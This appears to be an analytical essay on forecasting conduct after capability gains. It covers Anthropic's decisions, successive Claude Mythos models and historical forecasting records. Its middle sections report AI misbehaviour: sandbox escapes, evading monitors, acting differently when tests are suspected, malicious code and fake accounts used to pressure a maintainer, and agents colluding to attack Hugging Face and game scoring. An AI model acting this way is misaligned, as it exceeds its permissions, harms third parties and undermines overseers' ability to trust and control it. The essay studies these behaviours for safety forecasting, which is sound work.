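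A company that cared only about sales might also have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts don't want one that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. It would have been more revealing if OpenAI had withdrawn a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

Anthropic's autumn decisions are weak evidence for choosing among these four explanations, because all of them make a short delay by a leading company fairly likely. It would be more informative to see whether Anthropic extended the delay if a competitor pulled clearly ahead before January while Anthropic's safety work was still unfinished. The table starts by giving each explanation an equal chance of being the main reason for the delay, and uses invented figures for how likely Anthropic would be to extend it in that situation.

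| Main reason for the delay | Chance of extending it | Chance that this was the reason, if Anthropic extends | If it doesn't extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| New evidence of danger | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Government pressure | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Commercial interest | 10% | 7% | 36% |

The overall chance of an extension is the average of the four figures in the second column, or about 38%. After an extension, sincere belief would be about six times as likely as commercial interest to have been the main reason. If Anthropic started training on schedule instead, commercial interest would become the most likely of the four reasons, but at only 36%, because a company with sincere beliefs might also decide that it could do more good by keeping up.

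## Do gains in capability change conduct? Successive AI systems

Two successive AI models are less clearly the same actor than a company is at two points in its history. Facebook in 2014 was still the company that had promised privacy in 2007, although its owners, size and rivals had changed. Developers usually train a new generation of AI model from scratch, so it doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights. Evidence from the older model's behaviour therefore comes from a closely related system, and is more like a base rate than a track record.

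### What carries over between models

A new model usually comes from the same developer as the last one, with similar methods and much of the same data. But the later stages of training can differ in ways that affect behavior. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes alignment as "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the training that shapes how a finished model behaves. For example, Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating, but it did not catch all of them in time, and such a flaw can affect one model but not the next.

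Developers therefore have to decide how far evidence about one model extends to another. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) studied Claude Opus 4 closely and set conditions for applying its conclusions to later models. The conditions required similar capabilities and a similar risk profile. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Under these conditions, the old evidence applies fully only when the new model isn't much more capable.

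One model can also look like two actors. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. When Fable's filters block a request about hacking or biology, a different model answers it (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A refusal to write attack software would therefore be evidence about Fable's filters, which are a constraint, and would reveal very little about the model's disposition.

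### Why a weaker model's record can be the better evidence

In its April assessment, Anthropic argued that its earlier models could not have hidden a consistent hostile aim across the huge volume of work they did. If one had held such an aim, people would probably have seen signs of it. Nobody did, so the company's way of building models probably doesn't tend to produce hostile ones.

This is a good reply to the fourth view because, if Anthropic is right, these models could not have kept up a pretence. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that a developer's methods produce hostile models, and thinks hostile models of the older, clumsier kind would have revealed their hostility 95% of the time. The older models' clean record then lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If a hostile new model would reveal its hostility only half the time, its own clean record would lower the chance from 10% to only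 5.3%.

But the older models' record helps only if the new model resembles them. If the forecaster is 80% sure that it does, and otherwise goes back to her starting estimate of 10%, the chance is 2.4%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the old evidence doesn't apply. If she is only 50% sure, the chance is 5.3%, no better than she would get from the new model's own record. Anthropic made this kind of adjustment in April, in line with the first view's advice to keep the old data but discount it. The gap in ability between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so the company gave the argument less weight than before, but still some.

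Anthropic relied on its experience with earlier models again in August, when it assessed Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model it was using only internally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to that assessment on LessWrong, shows that the assessment depends heavily on the claim that models still can't secretly get around the company's oversight. If they can, an absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale.

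The company also distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in particular situations and which testers may miss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the second kind might appear only when a model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has enough leverage to gain a lot. Weaker models may never have been in either situation, in which case their record would contain no evidence of how they behave there.

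### How measured conduct changed

Anthropic released several models in 2026 and published enough about them to compare their conduct. For the tests in the table, it deliberately weakened a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, as reported by Pogorelec.

| Model | Available in 2026 | What Anthropic found |
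|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Its best-aligned model so far, but it sometimes worked around obstacles in concerning ways |
| Mythos 5 | June | Went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September | Less honest under pressure than other recent models |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Went outside in 3.3% of scenarios, but as an agent refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested |
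| Mythos 5.2 | November | Went outside in 3.1% of scenarios |

A forecaster who extended Mythos 5's record to Mythos 5.2 would have predicted a rate nearly 13 times too high. Mythos 5.2 was also more capable. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. So the more capable model did not behave worse on this measure.

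Other measures moved differently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports the low refusal rate alongside equal or better resistance to instructions that outsiders had hidden in material the model read. Conduct is therefore too broad to forecast with a single number. A forecaster has to specify which behaviour she means, because different behaviours can need different corrections, as the unemployment and growth figures did after 2008.

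A better-behaved model can also be riskier. In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview more aligned than any earlier model but still rated it riskier, because it was more capable and worked more independently. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how skill adds to the danger. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of all its runs.

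The two tests measure different things, but multiplying their results gives a rough idea of how inclination and skill offset each other. The earlier figures give at most 39% × 15%, or 5.9%, and the later ones give 3.1% × 45%, or 1.4%. If the fall in inclination is real, it outweighs the rise in skill. But if people used the later model a little over four times as much as the earlier one, it would escape unnoticed about as often in total.

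### When a model suspects a test

The fall might not be real, because models increasingly show *evaluation awareness*, meaning they notice that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In Anthropic's own tests, it voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models.

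Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios in Anthropic's sandbox test. If it committed no violations in those scenarios, its violation rate in the other 4% would have to be about 78% to produce the published overall rate of 3.1%. If its rate in the other 4% was instead 39%, the same as Mythos 5's overall rate, those scenarios would account for half of the 3.1%, and its rate when it suspected a test would be only 1.6%. The published rate therefore can't rule out that Mythos 5.2 behaves no better than Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test.

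Opus 5.5 had almost the same violation rate as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion were producing most of the good behaviour, Opus 5.5 should have behaved worse. This is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic and AISI had both found Mythos 5 unusually aggressive, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models improved through training or through awareness of being evaluated.

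Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may think that nobody real will get hurt. This possibility came up after an incident at AISI in July 2026. In a hacking exercise, AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had switched off Anthropic's general-release safeguards and had deliberately left internet access on, which was then their standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

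Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

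The model's stated belief that the targets were simulated doesn't explain its conduct well. If it had attacked because of that belief, the attacks should have largely stopped where it could recognise that the victims were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence against a model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, but a model that suspects a test may also behave well only because of that suspicion. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

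Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A system that can do that much unwritten thinking could also recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

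### What wider access revealed

Some of the most useful evidence came from mistakes that gave models more access than their testers intended. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

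Testing agents one at a time could not have shown what they would do once they could talk to each other. But the 700 agents could read each other's messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds. For estimating how often this will happen, the incident is closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, reports that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

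These episodes give very different base rates. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, a rate of about one in 47,000. In AISI's exercise, the rate of unauthorised actions affecting real people was 21%, nearly ten thousand times as high. The gap is probably partly because most of the 141,006 runs gave the model no reason to break a rule. If only 30 of them had (an invented number), the rate among those would be 10%. To estimate how often a model breaks rules when it has a reason to, a forecaster needs to know how many runs gave it one, and nobody has published that number.

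Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic argues it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, yet it did not notice these three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a review. That weakens the case built on earlier models' clean records, because a record can look clean when nobody has checked it carefully. Anthropic also became less confident, raising its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low in April to low by August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* adds that the Hugging Face attack made Anthropic less sure of one supporting argument, that severe misbehaviour wouldn't arise in a model nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave.

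However, the incidents mostly followed, at a larger scale, a pattern Anthropic had described in its April assessment. It had reported that models escalated their own access when something blocked them, and said that if a model ever tried to copy itself out of the company's control, the most likely cause would be an extreme attempt to get around an obstacle to its task. A forecaster who had read that assessment could have predicted the kind of misconduct, though probably not that hundreds of agents would join in.

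This resembles Arbital's smile-maker more than a treacherous turn. The agents seem to have been trying to complete their assigned tasks, or to score well on them, and wider access gave them new and worse ways to do it. This gives some support to the third view, because a known disposition explains much of what happened, and some to the second, because the change in opportunity came first. But most of the evidence about motive comes from what the models wrote, and Järviniemi and colleagues give good reason not to take that at face value.

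### How good the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. For each study, three of them judged whether it measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They called the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious flaws, not that the risk is small.

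No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test would be irresponsible. They also think their sample probably contains too many striking results, since studies that find nothing attract less attention.

The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and at least one of its conclusions now looks out of date. It rated *situational awareness*, which includes a model's understanding of its own circumstances, as "weakly implausible". That rating is hard to reconcile with a model that considers in 96% of cases that it may be in an alignment evaluation. But part of the review's reasoning still applies. A model may have been trained on so much text about AI testing that it habitually mentions that it may be in a test, in which case the mention would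 reveal little about how well it understands its situation.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by arguing that a model is unable to cause severe harm, whatever its aims. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled people to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment.

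The review also notes that developers are working to give models many of the abilities whose absence makes them safe. An argument from inability therefore stops holding as models improve, and the reviewers want anyone who makes one to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A forecaster using the second view should do the same, because an estimate of what an actor can't do is only as reliable as the latest measurement of its abilities.

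### Two readings of the same record

On one interpretation, how models act when given small real opportunities is good evidence of how they will act when given larger ones. The incidents involved real websites and real people, and the misconduct looked like an extension of habits Anthropic had already described. Mythos 5 also misbehaved at broadly similar rates in Anthropic's artificial sandbox (39%) and with AISI's live internet connection (21%), although the two tests counted different things. If this interpretation is right, developers can widen a model's access in stages and learn something reliable at each stage.

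On the other reading, none of this resembles decisive power. A model waiting for a chance to escape human control permanently would have no reason to take a much smaller opportunity, such as hacking a website. Carlsmith described this problem of a first attempt that has to succeed. Anthropic accepts that a model might decide it couldn't risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for months, in which case a clean record would not be enough. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because they would have visibly failed at it along the way, but that reassurance weakens with each generation.

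Ordinary use could better show whether the fall in misconduct was real. If training improved Mythos 5.2's conduct, its misconduct should have fallen by a similar proportion in runs where it had no reason to suspect a test. Suppose Mythos 5 went beyond its permissions in 20 of every 100,000 ordinary runs where it had something to gain. A thirteenfold reduction would leave fewer than two such cases for the newer model. If it had only become better at recognising tests, there would still be about 20. Researchers would have to select runs whose circumstances gave the model no reason to suspect a test, because its written reasoning might not mention its suspicions.

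A fall to two cases would favour the first reading, but a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same result. Comparing opportunities of different sizes would reveal more. If misconduct falls across generations where the gain is small and monitoring is close, but stays level or rises where the gain is large and detection is unlikely, models are becoming more selective, as the second reading predicts for systems that are learning to wait. If it falls by about the same amount everywhere, the first reading becomes more credible.

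Developers could also publish a forecast each time they widen a model's access. A sudden jump above the forecast would be strong evidence for the second reading, while a string of accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence for the first. A waiting model would also behave as usual at lower levels of access, so suppose forecasts come true 90% of the time if the first reading is right and 80% of the time if the second is. Five accurate forecasts in a row would then favor the first reading by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. People who hold the second reading could make such evidence more useful by saying in advance how large an opportunity a model would have to pass up before they changed their minds.

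## Do forecasters see departures from the record coming?

A developer that published forecasts of its models' conduct would build up a record of how well people predict such changes. Similar records already exist in other fields, where researchers have scored predictions about AI progress, the spread of nuclear weapons and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Most of these predictions are about whether something would change, not what an actor would do after a large gain in power. They therefore test whether people notice in time that the past has stopped being a good guide, which is only one part of the problem.

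### A tournament with a few large surprises

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025.

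Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
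| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

But the forecasters expected too much progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times. So adjusting every forecast toward more change would have made some of these forecasts worse.

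Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the no-change forecast or a simple forecast that recent trends would continue. The institute says the no-change forecast did so well despite the period's large surprises because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly.

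The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose, for example, that a large change occurs in 4 of 38 questions.

| Forecaster | Chance of change, in the 4 cases where it came | Chance of change, in the other 34 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no change | 0% | 0% | 0.105 |
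| Slow to expect change | 10% | 20% | 0.121 |
| Quicker to expect change | 25% | 25% | 0.115 |
| Can tell the cases apart | 50% | 5% | 0.029 |

The no-change forecast gets the worst possible score on the four changes and a perfect score on everything else, and its average still beats two of the three people. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster will notice when an actor is about to depart from its record. Someone who needs that warning should check separately how the forecaster did on the changes and how many false alarms she raised.

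The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend.

The institute also examined whether accuracy on short-run questions shows whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Some long-run forecasts may still be better than others, because thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a modest link. The questions may also have been poorly suited to the test. If people who worry about AI and people who don't both expect the same events by 2025, those events can't show which group is right. A forecaster's track record then has the same weakness as the opportunist's, since people with very different views would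 have produced much the same record.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

A no-change forecast should become easier to beat over longer periods, because more can change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the chance that each state on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders. Tetlock and his co-authors classed forecasters as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic.

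The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage, because it used the true frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Forecast | Nuclear weapons, 5 years | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| True base rate | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
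| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the no-change forecast was as accurate as any other over 5 years but clearly the least accurate over 25. India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. On the 25-year questions, experts gave the states that acquired nuclear weapons an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. Experts gave the other states 9%, compared with 13% from non-experts, so they weren't simply more alarmed than everyone else.

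Expertise made no difference on borders. One likely reason is that specialists understand the technical steps in building a bomb well, while no comparable body of knowledge explains when borders move. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters might reproduce most of the experts' success by asking whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions or aid could make it stop. In 1997, one forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea, and estimated that North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb. North Korea tested one nine years later.

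However, these states did not break sharply with their records. India had already exploded a device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea had weapons programmes when the forecasters answered. The experts did well at noticing which states were preparing for a change. They weren't asked what those states would do with the weapons, the harder question that American intelligence tried to answer in 1963.

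Many forecasters also understated how risk builds up over time. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance every five years comes to about 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more didn't raise it enough for longer periods. Someone can be right that an actor probably won't change its conduct soon and still be far too confident that it never will.

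The experts' success also depended partly on how events turned out. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Since we can observe only one outcome, we can't tell how much of the experts' advantage on this question was skill.

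Tetlock and his co-authors recommend a *logarithmic score* for rare disasters. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the penalty rises without limit as that probability approaches zero. The 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts of Olympiad gold are about equally bad by the Brier score, at 0.95 and 0.84. Their logarithmic scores are 3.8 and 2.5, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a departure that they merely think unlikely.

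The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. It covered slow-moving topics, chosen to give the forecasters a fair chance. It is good evidence that some long-range political forecasting is possible, but not that it usually works.

### Why experts expected no invasion of Ukraine

The border between Russia and Ukraine was one of the questions in 1997. It became urgent in late 2021, when Russia massed troops nearby and most published experts thought a full-scale invasion unlikely. In *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, Driedger and Polianskii (2023), who had also thought it unlikely, surveyed prominent forecasts from the months before the invasion to find out why experts held this view.

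Most of the experts reasoned from the harm an invasion would do to Russia. Russia would have to control a large and hostile country, and the head of a Russian research centre on Ukraine warned of "another Afghanistan". Western governments could shut Russian banks out of the international payments system and restrict imports of Russian energy. Casualties, isolation and economic damage might threaten the government's survival, which a large body of research had identified as one of its main aims. Russian leaders could see these risks, so the experts expected them to hold back.

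The invasion did harm Russia enormously, and Russian leaders had plenty of information suggesting it would. But the experts misjudged those leaders, who had become more willing to take risks and were too sure that the invasion would go well.

A later study by Driedger found that Russia had accepted growing risks in its military operations since the mid-2000s, from Georgia in 2008 through Crimea and eastern Ukraine to the invasion of 2022. The risks included foreign retaliation, discontent at home and getting stuck in a long conflict. Many experts had seen caution in the earlier operations because Russia had often preferred limited or deniable force. One analyst, Eugene Chausovsky, wrote that Russia had been "rather conservative and risk-averse" when using its military.

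Both readings had some basis, because the earlier operations showed some care about risk on average but were becoming bolder. But nobody had measured that trend before the invasion, and it is much easier to see once the largest operation is included. Other warning signs were ambiguous. Assassinations abroad and the hacking of the German parliament might have shown that Russia took reckless risks, or only that it had correctly judged that it could get away with these acts.

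Most of the evidence that the government was overconfident came afterwards. Former officials described a culture of telling the leadership what it wanted to hear. American intelligence chiefs said that Vladimir Putin doubted the West would respond forcefully, partly because energy prices were high that winter. Russia also left large reserves in Western institutions, which then froze them. Its foreign minister said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions.

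Like the outside experts who misjudged Russia, Russian leaders may have relied too much on past behavior, in their case that of Western governments. The sanctions that followed Russia's attacks in 2014 had largely spared its oil and gas, and Germany had gone ahead with a new Russian gas pipeline. Russian leaders may have inferred from this that the next round of sanctions would be bearable too.

Driedger and Polianskii don't blame cost-benefit reasoning itself, because a forecaster can include risk tolerance and misjudgement in the calculation. Suppose an expert thought Russia had a 5% chance of invading if its leaders saw the costs clearly, and an 80% chance if they badly underestimated them. If she thought there was a 25% chance that they had badly underestimated the costs, her forecast should have been about 24%. Most of that figure comes from the possibility that the leaders underestimated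 the costs, which an expert who only listed the costs would have left out.

Some experts did state this assumption. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, thought the invasion might not happen if Putin "understands all this, as one hopes he does". Driedger and Polianskii find that the better forecasts considered several causes and were open about their assumptions. That is plausible, but a guarded forecast without a probability is hard to score. For example, "unlikely, unless the leaders have misjudged the costs" would have seemed right whether or not the invasion happened.

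The case counts against a simple version of the third view, since experts who treated Russia's caution as a lasting trait were wrong. It also shows how the second view can fail when a forecaster relies on her own estimate of an actor's prospects instead of the actor's estimate. But it tests whether forecasters notice a departure from the record more than whether they can forecast conduct after a jump in capability, because Russia had not recently become far more powerful. Its leaders and many Western officials had greatly overestimated its army's strength relative to Ukraine's.

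### A crowd that changed its mind

Some forecasters did see the invasion coming. The forecasting site Metaculus collects probabilities from many people, who update them as news arrives, and combines them into one forecast. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists the combined forecasts of a Russian invasion that year. The last column of the table shows how informative the forecasters must have found the news since the previous date, if they updated consistently.

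| Date | Chance of invasion | Likelihood ratio of the news since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 12 February | 65% | 1.7 |
| 19 February | 75% | 1.6 |
| 22 February | 89% | 2.7 |

Metaculus gives no reasons for these movements, but the dates fit the public events. Talks between Russia and Western governments failed in January. On 11 February the United States warned that an invasion could begin at any time. On 21 February Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine and ordered troops into them. If these events moved the forecast, the crowd gave more weight to what Russia was doing at the time than to how it had behaved before.

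The starting point mattered as much as the updating. The four ratios multiply to about 15, so the crowd's forecast rose from 35% to 89%. A forecaster who started at 5% and gave the news the same weight would have reached only 44% two days before the invasion, so even after updating sensibly she would have thought Russia more likely than not to hold back.

This is a good forecast of a single event. A crowd that reacts strongly to troop movements will also raise false alarms, and Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 without launching a full-scale invasion. To find out whether Metaculus can tell a real threat from a bluff, researchers would need to check its forecasts across many such crises, including those that didn't end in an invasion.

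### Forecasting AI progress after the trend changed

Forecasters have had more practice with AI, but have often repeated the same mistake. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they greatly underestimated progress, then did so again in a follow-up contest despite knowing about their earlier error.

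Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a later set of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had done better but still expected it to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote.

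Todd forecast faster AI progress than most people did, but still underestimated progress in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

One reason was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one, much like the forecasters under the first view who pooled data from before and after a break. Suppose an ability had been doubling every year and then began doubling every six months. Over the next 18 months, the old trend implies growth of 2.8 times and the new one 8 times. Splitting the difference between the two rates gives 4.8 times, which is far off whichever trend holds. That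 was a reasonable guess while both trends seemed possible, but a forecaster should have moved towards the new trend as evidence for it arrived. Todd did so by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that.

Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been good. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

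Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd adds that AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Although most forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve, they correctly expected it to have had little effect on employment or economic output by now.

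### The revisions of November 2026

Some of these forecasters changed their minds sharply within a few weeks. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. At that time Kokotajlo, who expected rapid progress soonest, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

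Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by the end of that year. The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

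Three days later, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, described a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, citing METR's findings and progress in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who changed their forecasts in response to METR's report, as well as many sceptics. Because these forecasters were reacting to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion independently.

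In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are revising their views too quickly. METR measured how much faster AI research was going at one company, not whether AI that can do AI research would soon surpass people at everything else. Those who expect slower progress mostly doubt the latter, because they think obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields will delay it.

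How far a forecaster should update therefore depends on how likely she already thought the second step was. Suppose she saw a 30% chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that this would produce AI superior to experts in every field by then. Her overall forecast was 15%. If METR's report raises the first figure to 80%, her overall forecast becomes 40%. Another forecaster who agreed with her about the first step, both before and after the report, but gave the second only a 10% chance would go from 3% to 8%. Evidence about the first step alone could not take the second forecaster above 10%.

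The disagreement continued after the report. In a debate on 27 November, described in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that accelerating progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

A sharp revision isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgement. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be about as likely to revise in one direction as the other, because they should already have made any revision they could foresee. People who are repeatedly surprised by fast progress, as in Steinhardt's contests, are probably reacting too little. The *AI 2027* forecasts have moved both ways, becoming more cautious when progress fell behind the scenario and less cautious in November. Nobody can score the new forecasts yet. They also concern when AI will gain these abilities, and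 a forecaster could get the date right without knowing how the AI will then behave.

### Whether AI forecasters make the same mistakes

AI systems now make forecasts too, and by the summer of 2026 the best were about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction sites, which often concern one-off events. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical estimate of how they would have done since.

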